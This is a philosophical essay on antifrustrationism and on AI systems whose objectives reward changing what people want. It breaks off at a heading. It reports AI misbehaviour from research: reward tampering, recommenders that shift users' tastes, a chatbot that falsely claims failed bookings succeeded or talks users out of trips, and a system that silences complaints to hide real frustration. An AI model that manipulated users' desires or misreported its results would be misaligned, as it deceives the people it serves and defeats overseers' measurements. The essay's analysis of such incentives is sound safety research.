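Killing a person ends all her frustrations and prevents new ones. If nothing else mattered, antifrustrationists would have to recommend killing nearly everyone, since hardly anyone can expect to get everything she will want.

Antifrustrationists answer that people want to live. A chapter on minimalist theories of well-being from the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that, under antifrustrationism, a person doesn't have to experience a harm for it to be bad for her. An early death can therefore be bad for her when it frustrates her preferences or ruins her life's projects. Killing someone also differs from not creating them. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, many people who see no value in creating new preferences and then satisfying them can still object to thwarting existing ones. An antifrustrationist can therefore think that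 killing a couple's child is terrible, even if it would have been no loss had they never had the child.

Not all of a person's desires count against killing her. If she wants a hot lunch tomorrow only on the assumption that she will be alive, her death cancels the desire. The philosopher Bernard Williams called desires without such a condition "categorical". A mother's wish to see her daughter grow up is a good example, because she wants to be alive to see it.

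The wish to live is clearly categorical, but whether antifrustrationists can count its frustration again depends on timing. Suppose a woman has wanted for twenty years, with strength 10, to live to old age. If she lived another forty years, her unmet desires would have a total strength of 3 throughout, producing 120 units of frustration. Instead, someone now kills her painlessly in her sleep. She has no desires once she is dead, so if only frustration from now on counts, her wish to live adds nothing to the total and her death is an improvement of 120. If the years in which she held the wish count, as Wessels thinks they do, its frustration adds 10 × 20 = 200 units, and her death makes her life worse by 80.

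Antifrustrationists therefore have good reason to agree with Wessels. But if a wish can count after its owner has died, it is hard to see why it should stop counting when a drug removes it and its owner lives on. Otherwise a killer could avoid harming his victim by first removing her wish to live and any other desire that depended on her survival. The neuroscientist whom Zinke fears could do this by starting with her wish that nobody tamper with her will to live. Anyone who finds this absurd should conclude that the order of removal makes no difference, although Zinke's defence of changing protected desires relied on it.

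One might separate the two cases by asking whether the person changed her mind. Someone who thinks it over and no longer wants to be an astronaut has withdrawn the wish. A woman who dies in her sleep hasn't withdrawn hers, and neither has a woman whose wish disappears because of a drug in her tea. If a wish stops counting only when it is withdrawn, growing up is harmless while murder and secret drugging are not, which is roughly what most people think. But Wessels describes desire theories as classically neutral about where a desire comes from, so that a desire produced by a kindly upbringing counts no more than one produced by a pill. A theorist who accepts this neutrality needs to explain why the way a desire ends should matter.

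Counting by years also gives odd results about whose death is worse. Suppose two women both want, with strength 10, to live to ninety, and one has wanted this for ten years and the other for fifty. Killing the younger woman would produce 100 units of frustration, and killing the older woman would produce 500. Killing the younger woman would also prevent more years of future frustration. On both counts killing her appears less bad, but most people think it is worse to die young. An antifrustrationist can reply that the younger woman probably has more plans that depend on her survival, but she may not hold them strongly enough, or have held them long enough, to reverse the result.

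None of this helps someone who has no desire that death would frustrate. Suppose a man with no family or projects enjoys his days well enough and doesn't mind whether he wakes up tomorrow. Antifrustrationism implies that dying painlessly tonight would be better for him if even one of his future desires would go unmet.

Antifrustrationists can doubt that many people lack a desire to go on living. On Yu's account of desire, a man who would jump out of the way of a bus probably wants to live, even if he says he doesn't. They can also point to the people who would miss him, and to the fear that everyone would feel if killing indifferent people were permitted. These are good reasons not to kill people who seem indifferent to living. They apply less well to a newborn baby, who has no idea of the future and may have no desire to go on living, even in Yu's broad sense. Antifrustrationists also can't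 object that death deprives her of desires she would later have formed and satisfied, because they don't count that as a loss.

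## Why an AI that minimizes frustration would have reason to change what people want

Antifrustrationists who dislike deleting people's desires can usually reply that deletion is slow and unreliable, so it is better to give Ann her apple and teach Mara to read. This reply depends on what people can do now, and a capable AI system might make desires much easier to change. Engineers often build such systems to choose actions whose outcomes score well on some measure, called an objective. If the objective is to minimize total frustration, the system can lower it by changing either the world or what people want.

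A frustration-minimizing objective fits on one line:

- *F* = Σ *sᵢuᵢ*

The sum runs over all the preferences people hold. For each preference *i*, *sᵢ* is its strength, and *uᵢ* is 1 if it is unmet and 0 if it is met. Lower totals are better. *F* is the antifrustrationist score with the sign reversed, measured at a single moment. Adding up *F* over the years takes into account again how long preferences stay unmet.

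A system can reduce *F* by giving Maria her house by the sea, which changes *u* from 1 to 0. It can also reduce *F* by making her want the house less, which lowers *s*, or by making her stop wanting it, which removes the preference from the sum. Equal reductions in *F* count the same, however the system achieves them.

### Fifty people and a budget

Suppose fifty people each have one unmet desire of strength 4, so *F* is 200. The system has 100 units of resources. Satisfying one of these desires takes 5 units, and removing one takes 1.

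If the system only satisfies desires, it can help 20 people before the money runs out, and the unmet desires of the other 30 leave *F* at 120. If it removes desires instead, it can reach all 50 people at a total cost of 50, and *F* falls to 0. Antifrustrationists think a satisfied desire and an absent one are equally good for each person, but the system strictly prefers removal because it is cheaper.

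The system could also reduce *F* to 0 by satisfying 12 of the desires and removing the other 38, at a cost of 98. Most people would prefer this plan because twelve people get what they want. But *F* is the same, so the system has no reason to prefer it, and if it has any other use for the money, it has a reason to avoid the extra cost.

These prices are invented, and some desires, such as hunger, are surely cheaper to satisfy than to remove, so the system would probably buy food. If it took the cheaper route for each desire, it would be most likely to remove those that are expensive to satisfy, such as wishes for a decent house or a university education. Poor people have more unmet wishes of this kind than rich people, so the system would have most reason to change the desires of the people Sen and Nussbaum were worried about.

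Removing a desire can score better than satisfying it even when the prices are equal, because a satisfied desire may be frustrated later. Suppose each satisfied desire has a 5 percent chance of going unmet each year. If the system satisfies all fifty, the expected frustration is 50 × 4 × 0.05 = 10 a year. If it removes all fifty, the expected frustration is 0, unless some come back, as a craving for alcohol might when the injections stop.

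By the same reasoning, the system has a reason to remove desires that are already satisfied. Suppose Maria owns a house she loves. A storm could destroy it and leave her desire for it frustrated, and on antifrustrationism she loses nothing if she stops caring about the house while she still owns it. Preventing desires from forming might be even easier, as with the parents who raised their daughter never to think about school.

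### Clicks, rocks and diamonds

Computer scientists reached a more general version of this worry independently of antifrustrationism. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media typically aim to maximize clicks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm can get more clicks if, instead of just showing users things they like, it changes them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He also argued that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm learns to modify its environment, which in this case is "the user's mind". Russell adds that these algorithms aren't particularly intelligent, so the strategy doesn't require an understanding of psychology.

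Whether platforms have changed people's politics in this way is an empirical question. Clicks are a poor measure of whether people get what they want, but a system with a better objective might also change people's preferences. Russell proposes building machines that learn human preferences and try to satisfy them. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last part of his book, lists as one difficulty that such a machine might control people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

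Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed a related problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn it a high total reward, and a reward function determines how much each situation is worth. The system tampers with its reward if it inappropriately influences this process instead of doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

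Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether a rock earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start out rewarding rocks. The settings change to the intended ones if the agent passes the user. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on its square. An agent that maximizes its total reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. If we think of the settings as a person's tastes, the agent has given her a taste for rocks and then satisfied it, much as Fehige's pill and red paint did for Kate.

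Designers often train the reward function on people's judgements because it is hard to write a good one from scratch. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines feedback tampering as influencing the users who train such a reward function, which a system could do by changing what those users like.

Everitt and colleagues make an exception for reward functions that already give every situation the highest possible reward, since an agent has nothing to gain by tampering with them. A person without desires is equivalent for a frustration-minimizing system, because she contributes 0 to *F* whatever happens. Removing all of a person's desires therefore makes her as easy as possible for the system to deal with.

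The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group interested in reducing suffering, lists how to reply to critics of antifrustrationism as an open research question. In online debates about negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize what is bad, people have also asked whether an AI that minimized frustrated preferences would sooner alter people or kill them. Altering them seems to cause less frustration at first, because killing frightens people and leaves others in mourning. But once the AI had removed everyone's desires, including the wish to live, nobody would mind dying, and killing people would stop new desires from forming. The objection that such an AI would kill people therefore still applies even if it can remove their desires.

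### When a system has this incentive

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its reward. For changes in what people want, this comes down to four conditions:

- The objective scores outcomes by the preferences people have later.
- The system can affect those preferences.
- It plans far enough ahead to benefit from the change.
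- Nothing else in the objective outweighs the benefit.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an influence incentive. An objective creates one if every plan that scores highest on the objective makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

In the example of the fifty people, the definition implies an influence incentive at some budgets but not others. With 250 to spend, the system could satisfy everyone, so one of the best plans leaves their desires alone. There is therefore no influence incentive, at least if the system considers only *F* immediately afterwards. With 100 to spend, there is an influence incentive, because every plan that reduces *F* to 0 removes at least 38 desires. Even with the larger budget, the risk that satisfied desires will go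 unmet later can create the incentive.

To show the effect of scoring an AI by a person's later preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. The assistant has removed a desire that was hard to satisfy, but Alice might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

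Some existing training methods come close to meeting this condition, according to Carroll and colleagues. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning generally count each click as it happens, so the user's state of mind at that moment determines the score. Developers also train chatbots on comparisons that people make after reading the answers, so an answer can influence the person who judges it. Scoring everything by Alice's original wishes would avoid rewarding the assistant for changing them, but it would also hold her to those wishes even if she later had good reasons to change her mind.

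Planning ahead matters because changing someone often lowers a system's score at first. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he is shown scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that plans for two steps breaks even by influencing him, and one that plans for three or more scores higher than it would by doing nothing.

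They also prove a more general result for cases where what a person wants changes once and irreversibly. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any average the system could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. For a frustration-minimizing system, the best possible average is 0, which it can reach by permanently removing all of a person's desires. Anyone who would otherwise have some lasting frustration therefore meets the condition. If the system planned far enough ahead, it would have a reason to remove the person's desires even if doing so made her miserable for a year.

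Short-sighted systems aren't necessarily safe either. Clickbait can raise a user's engagement immediately but make her trust the recommendations less later, so a system that plans only one step ahead may choose it where a more far-sighted one would not. Similarly, if a drug removed a desire within the hour, a system that minimized only the next measurement of *F* would have reason to use it.

The fourth condition seems the most hopeful for antifrustrationists, since most people wish to be left alone, and *F* includes that wish like any other. Suppose each of the fifty people also wishes, with strength 5, that nobody alter what she wants. Removing only her original desire would make things worse, because it would replace a frustration of strength 4 with one of strength 5. But the system can also remove the protective wish. Removing both uses 2 units per person, or exactly 100 in total, and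 *F* falls to 0 again because, as written, it no longer includes a wish that the system has erased.

These arguments concern which actions would score best. A system might never discover a way of changing people, or might not be capable enough to use it. Everitt and colleagues point out that their causal diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't show that one exists.

### Maximizing satisfaction

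A system that follows the symmetric view has similar incentives and some worse ones. Suppose that, at a cost of 2, the system can also replace one of the fifty original desires with a desire of strength 10 for something the person already has.

| What the system does | Cost | Frustration (*F*) | Satisfaction minus frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| Satisfies 20 desires | 100 | 120 | −40 |
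| Removes all 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfies 12 and removes 38 | 98 | 0 | +48 |
| Replaces all 50 | 100 | 0 | +500 |

If replacement is impossible, the satisfaction-maximizer behaves somewhat better than the frustration-minimizer. It also removes the desires of people it can't afford to satisfy, but it spends the rest of the budget giving twelve people what they want. When money is tight, it favours removing a desire only if that costs less than half as much as satisfying it, because its scoring counts satisfying a desire twice as much as removing one. The frustration-minimizer favours removal whenever it is cheaper.

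If replacement is possible, though, the satisfaction-maximizer puts all its resources into it. It can increase satisfaction further by making the new desires stronger or adding more of them, so it never finishes. It would in effect become Zinke's preference adjustment machine, whereas a system that minimizes frustration has no reason to create new desires.

The man in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* is happy without the pill, but a satisfaction-maximizer has reason to give it to him, because he could be more satisfied as somebody who loves reading science. A frustration-minimizer has reason to change only the desires that are unmet or might become so, which includes nearly all of his, since he could lose Sam, his friends or his career. He therefore has little reason to feel safer with a frustration-minimizer.

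### Silencing complaints

No system can observe *F* directly, so designers would probably have the system rely on what people say they want and lack. This gives it a third way to score well. Suppose it measures frustration by the complaints people send in, and it can make complaining so tedious that people give up, using 0.5 units of resources per person. It can then bring the measured total down to 0 with 25 units, half of what removing the fifty desires would take, while the real total stays at 200.

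A system can also stop people complaining by deceiving them. The woman whose brother died abroad might report no unmet preference about him if a system forged cheerful letters in his name, but her preference would still be frustrated.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, the information it receives about the world. Silence and forged letters are ways of tampering with its inputs. Removing a desire is different because it changes what counts as a good outcome for the person.

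Antifrustrationists can therefore condemn the silencing and the forgery on their own terms, because neither reduces frustration. They can't make this objection to removing desires. In practice, however, someone monitoring the system would find it hard to tell removal from the other two. Complaints might fall because people had what they wanted, had stopped wanting it, or had stopped mentioning it, and Sen's widows show how little we can infer from a lack of complaints.

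### A theory of value is not an objective

Antifrustrationists can reply that they have never proposed giving *F* to a machine as its goal. Their theory is about what makes outcomes better or worse, and it doesn't imply that anyone should build a system to pursue the best outcome by that measure. A doctor might think that a hospital's only purpose is health and still refuse to let a computer run the hospital to minimize recorded illness, since the computer could do this by discouraging people from seeing a doctor. Similarly, an antifrustrationist might want an AI system to help people with what they ask for and leave their desires alone, because she expects this to cause less frustration in the long run.

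An antifrustrationist has good reasons to expect that building such a system would go badly. The system could misjudge what people want, or remove a desire that many other desires depend on. Its owners could use it to make tenants or voters easier to please. Many people would be frightened to live near it, and some of the changes might be irreversible. Symmetric theorists need the same reply to explain why nobody should build a satisfaction-maximizer, so antifrustrationists aren't making a special excuse for their own theory.

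The reply refutes the claim that antifrustrationists must want to build this machine. But accepting it means accepting that *F* is not a safe instruction, and that designers would have to add protections for people's existing desires that aren't part of the theory. An antifrustrationist can justify these protections only as safeguards, and her case for them weakens as changing desires becomes more reliable, which is when they would matter most.

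She also has to accept the outcome if a system removes the fifty desires without mistakes, fear or side effects, because by her theory this is as good for the fifty people as getting what they wanted. On Everitt and colleagues' account, whether a system has tampered with its reward function depends on what its designers assumed it would leave alone. Designers who thought that removing a desire was as good as satisfying it would have no reason to assume that the system would leave people's desires alone, and they could regard the removals as the system working properly. An antifrustrationist who agrees with Wessels that lost desires still count can say that something went wrong for the fifty people, but the formula would then have to include the erased desires.

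## Evidence that AI systems shift what people want

Nobody seems to have trained an AI system to minimize *F*, the total strength of people's unmet preferences, so there is no direct evidence of what such a system would do. Researchers have instead studied systems that are rewarded when people click on something or approve of an answer. These systems can also improve their scores by changing what people want, but not always in the direction that would lower *F*. Engagement often rises when people want more of what the system offers, whereas *F* falls when they want less. Evidence that a recommender gave people new tastes is therefore more relevant to desire replacement than to desire removal.

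A person's behaviour can also change without a change in what they want. Suppose Maria talks to a chatbot about the house she wants by the sea and then stops looking at advertisements for houses. She may have stopped because the chatbot told her that the coast is eroding, in which case her beliefs have changed, and she would start looking again if she learned that the coast was safe. Or she may no longer want to live by the sea, and only this change would end her frustration. Researchers can observe what people do and ask them what they believe, but they have to infer what people want from their actions and answers.

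A system can also change people by accident. The argument about incentives is the more specific claim that a system will learn to change people if doing so earns it a reward.

### Simulated recommender systems

Some of the early evidence came from simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two systems that showed lists of items to simulated users. Both were designed to maximize engagement, but one optimized only for the next choice and the other planned ahead.

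The simulated users picked items that suited their current tastes, with some randomness. They then shifted their tastes towards ones they expected the system to serve well, though they also gave some weight to what they already liked. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences. It resembles Elster's sour grapes, since people come to like what they expect to get. Users with some tastes chose less randomly than users with others, which made them more rewarding for a system to serve.

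The table shows average total engagement, valued by three different sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to value the items | Short-sighted system | Planning system |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Their tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The planning system moved users' tastes towards a single point, where it could serve them well. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less far. The planning system did better when judged by the tastes users had at the time, but it gave them nothing of value when judged by the tastes they started with. Symmetric theorists who treat engagement as satisfaction would go by users' tastes at the time, while a preference-affecting theorist like St. Jules would give more weight to their original tastes.

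In this simulation the users' desires changed, and the change earned the planning system a higher reward. But Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a planning system would act on its incentive to change people. The result shows that an ordinary engagement objective can produce this behaviour if people's tastes are malleable in the way the simulation assumes, but it doesn't show that real tastes are malleable in that way.

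In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) assumed instead that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side later. This greatly simplifies a finding from research on social media, that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarized. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a system that recommended 30 political articles to one user at a time. Each user started with a probability of clicking on articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. For the strongly left-wing user, this was 40 percent for the left-wing source and 10 percent for each of the others. Seeing opposing articles could raise a partisan user's probability of clicking on articles from her own side to at most 75 percent.

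The system earned a reward for each click. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. It spent the second half recommending left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarize the centrist, so it mainly recommended articles she already liked.

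The detour through unpopular articles is hard to explain unless the system had learned to increase its reward by changing its users. It did the same to users it had not been trained on. But it earned only about as much reward as a simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per article.

It is less clear that this simulation involves desires. Its users consist of click probabilities, so strictly the system changed only their behaviour, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably. Someone who starts clicking on more left-wing articles may want to read more of them, be more convinced that they are true, or just be angrier.

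Neither simulation measures how much real recommenders change what people want. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice had yet to be measured. Measuring it is difficult because platforms record clicks rather than tastes. Researchers would need to know what people wanted before and after using a platform, and also how their wants would have changed without it, since tastes change for reasons unrelated to recommenders.

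### Chatbots trained on approval

The simulated recommenders could change their simulated users only in ways the designers had built in. A chatbot has more options, since it can flatter, mislead or argue. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot would learn to do if it were rewarded for users' approval. They started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it further on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers over several rounds.

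The experiment used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users strongly wanted to do something harmful and liked being encouraged. In the second, they were undecided about trying a harmful activity. In the other two, they asked political questions or wanted help with a booking. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the first group, to leave out the drawbacks when advising the undecided, and to agree with even extreme political opinions. It also learned to deceive people about their bookings.

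Not every user rewards bad advice, so in the first kind of conversation the researchers also varied the share who do. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its average behaviour therefore looked fine, and it scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

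Most of this doesn't involve a change of desire. Users who got encouragement already wanted to do the harmful thing. Undecided users became much more likely to do it, which is a change of behaviour, and the model's omissions probably worked by misleading them about the risks.

The booking conversations come closest to removing a desire. The booking software returned an error, and users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it admitted this. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to carry on as though nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

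The researchers then had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead. As with the forged letters from the dead brother, an antifrustrationist can condemn the false confirmation, but not a remark about the weather that makes the traveller lose interest in his trip. Even Zinke's rule allows changing a preference that nobody can satisfy, but although this chatbot couldn't book the trip, the traveller could probably have booked it elsewhere if the chatbot had told him about the error.

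Williams and colleagues classified what the chatbot wrote, and we can't tell from that whether the simulated travellers lost their wish to travel. A remark about bad weather would also mainly change what someone believes about a trip. The experiment shows that rewarding a chatbot for approval can teach it to try to talk people out of things, but not that it succeeds in changing what they want.

The experiment had no real users, and a language model playing a gullible person may be easier to please than anyone real. The researchers got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. Training the chatbot to plan over as many as ten exchanges was unstable and didn't make its behaviour significantly more harmful than planning over one or two. So the experiment provides little evidence about systems that accept a low score now to benefit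 from changing someone later.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user. The researchers set the level of friendliness by directly adjusting the model's internal activity instead of giving it instructions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

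The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones in the four-week trial. Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available.

| Outcome | Difference | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek companionship from AI in future | +5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) | Desire |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 | Feeling |
| Belief that AI is conscious and has feelings | +4.93 | Belief |
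| Choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end | No significant difference | Behaviour |

The result for future companionship, which takes account of what people said before the trial, is probably the best evidence in these studies that a chatbot can change a desire. A single conversation had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later, which suggests that the change depended on repeated contact. Talking about emotional and personal topics instead of politics also increased the wish for AI companionship, by 7.5 points.

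Greater enjoyment doesn't explain why people came to want the friendly chatbot more. They rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the same period. Kirk and colleagues describe this as people wanting something more without liking it more, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the friendly version also discussed personal topics.

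That classification treats sadness at parting as a measure of wanting, which is questionable because a person can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting another one. The question about future companionship is closer to measuring a desire in the sense used here, though it relies on self-reports and the effect is modest. Participants answered it at the end of a month of daily use, so their answers can't show whether the wish lasted after daily use stopped.

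The trial also doesn't show a system learning to change people for a reward, because the researchers set how friendly each version was and didn't reward the model for making people want its company. Ordinary training might have a similar effect, though. Developers often train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, and friendliness is most appealing at the start. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and found that they became friendlier between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.3 on the trial's scale, where the friendliest version was at 1. The version at 0.5 produced the strongest wish for more companionship.

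On the symmetric view, the new wish is good for people as long as they can keep satisfying it, but antifrustrationism doesn't count it as a gain. The same is true of Parfit's addictive drug. Participants' emotional and social health did not detectably improve after a month with the friendly versions. Their sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose their daily conversations. A system that minimized frustration would have had no reason to create the wish, so the trial supports worries about engagement more than worries about *F*.

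### Persuasion

AI systems have become very good at changing people's opinions, but this is only relevant here if it changes what people want and the change lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four former world champions. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

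Favouring a policy is a preference in the sense used here, so a lasting shift would count as a change of desire. But people gave their second rating as soon as the conversation ended, so we can't tell whether the shift lasted. The AI systems also seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A woman who comes to favour a new railway because she has learned that it would shorten her journey to work already wanted a shorter journey, and has changed her mind only about how to get it.

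The donations are a change in behaviour and may not reflect a change in desire. Someone may give money because she has come to care about children abroad, or because she always cared and somebody finally asked her. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade people, so the results don't show what the systems would learn to do for a reward.

### Ordinary conversations

Trials can't show how often chatbots change people when no researcher has told the chatbots to. To study this, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for signs that users had come to believe something false, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their own values. To protect users'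 privacy, the researchers had other Claude models read and classify the conversations.

The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of the sampled conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). They found no distorted value judgements, which are the closest of the three to a change of desire. A separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate must have contained some distorted value judgements, since the researchers report how users rated those conversations.

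In the cases of distorted action, people typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or suggested, and then regretted it. Some said the message hadn't sounded like them. These people did something they didn't want to do, so their behaviour had changed but not their desires. Those who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, mostly kept believing them and expressed no regret.

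Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, so training a chatbot on raw approval could reinforce whatever produced them. But developers don't usually train on raw approval alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how good people will find an answer and supplies the reward in training. They used it to pick the highest-scoring answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so the model neither clearly rewarded nor discouraged them.

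All these figures come from single conversations, and the researchers think they probably underestimate the problem. A user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back to say so. The method also can detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognizes, in the same conversation, that something went wrong. A user can regret a judgement only if she still has the values it went against, so if a chatbot had completely removed one of her desires, she would have nothing to regret. Like Faith after the more thorough pill, she would be content with the result, and she might well give the conversation a good rating.

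## Objectives meant to remove the incentive to change people

People are unlikely to complain about a desire they have lost, so designers need to choose an objective that gives a system no reason to remove desires.

### A reward function that changes

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, which also defined influence incentives, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function normally stays fixed, but Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" *θ* the person might be in. A cognitive state covers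 anything about the person that affects how she rates the system's actions, including her beliefs, moods, and preferences.

- Ordinary model: action *a* turns state *s* into *s′* and scores *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).
- Changing rewards: action *a* turns (*s*, *θ*) into (*s′*, *θ′*), and each version of the person gives the step her own score, *Rθ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he did believe them, he would want the system always to show them, even if he later lost interest. No plan is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, and designers can resolve it only by deciding which of Bob's evaluations counts.

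Two more of their examples test the possible answers. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but once she had some energy she would be glad of them and would want more the next time she was tired.

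| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changes them | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Changes them | Changes him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves them alone | Changes him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Leaves them alone | Changes him |
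| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves them alone | Changes him |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |

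Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which allows a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

Bob and Diana share a column because their examples have the same mathematical structure and the same numbers. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch, but no general formula that depends only on the structure can produce both results.

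Derek's case shows that ignoring later preferences doesn't always protect the earlier ones. An assistant that scores everything by his present ambition has a reason to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone, but they do so by making the system do nothing, so Diana also stays on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are so cautious that the system may have nothing useful to do. They doubt that a neat solution exists, though they point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. Their result is stronger because it holds even when the problem is made easier by assuming that designers already know every version of the person and how each one arises. In practice, designers would have to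 learn this, and also work out what "doing nothing" means for a system that people use every day.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this work but are more willing to judge which changes are good. They argue that designers should govern how preferences develop, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also point out that asking people what they want partly creates the answer, which is a problem for any objective that relies on a record of what someone originally wanted. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent.

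### Three people

Three invented cases can show what the various proposals would do in practice.

- Maria wants the house by the sea with strength 4 and has no hope of getting it. She hasn't asked anyone to change what she wants.
- Erik craves alcohol with strength 6 but isn't drinking. He wants, with strength 8, to be rid of the craving, and has asked for help.
- Lena is six and likes books about horses. Her tastes are still forming, and she uses an AI reading tutor.

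A system that minimizes *F*, the total strength of unmet preferences, gains 4 from erasing Maria's wish and 14 from erasing Erik's craving. A good rule would stop the system from erasing Maria's wish, allow it to help Erik, and let Lena's tastes develop without the system deciding what they should be.

ParetoUD blocks the plan to erase Maria's wish if she minds having it erased, because she then rates the plan below doing nothing. But it can also block Erik's treatment, even though he rates treatment above doing nothing. Every possible version of Erik has a veto, so the system can't treat him if one of them wants to drink on a Friday night and would throw the medicine away.

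### Scoring by the original preferences

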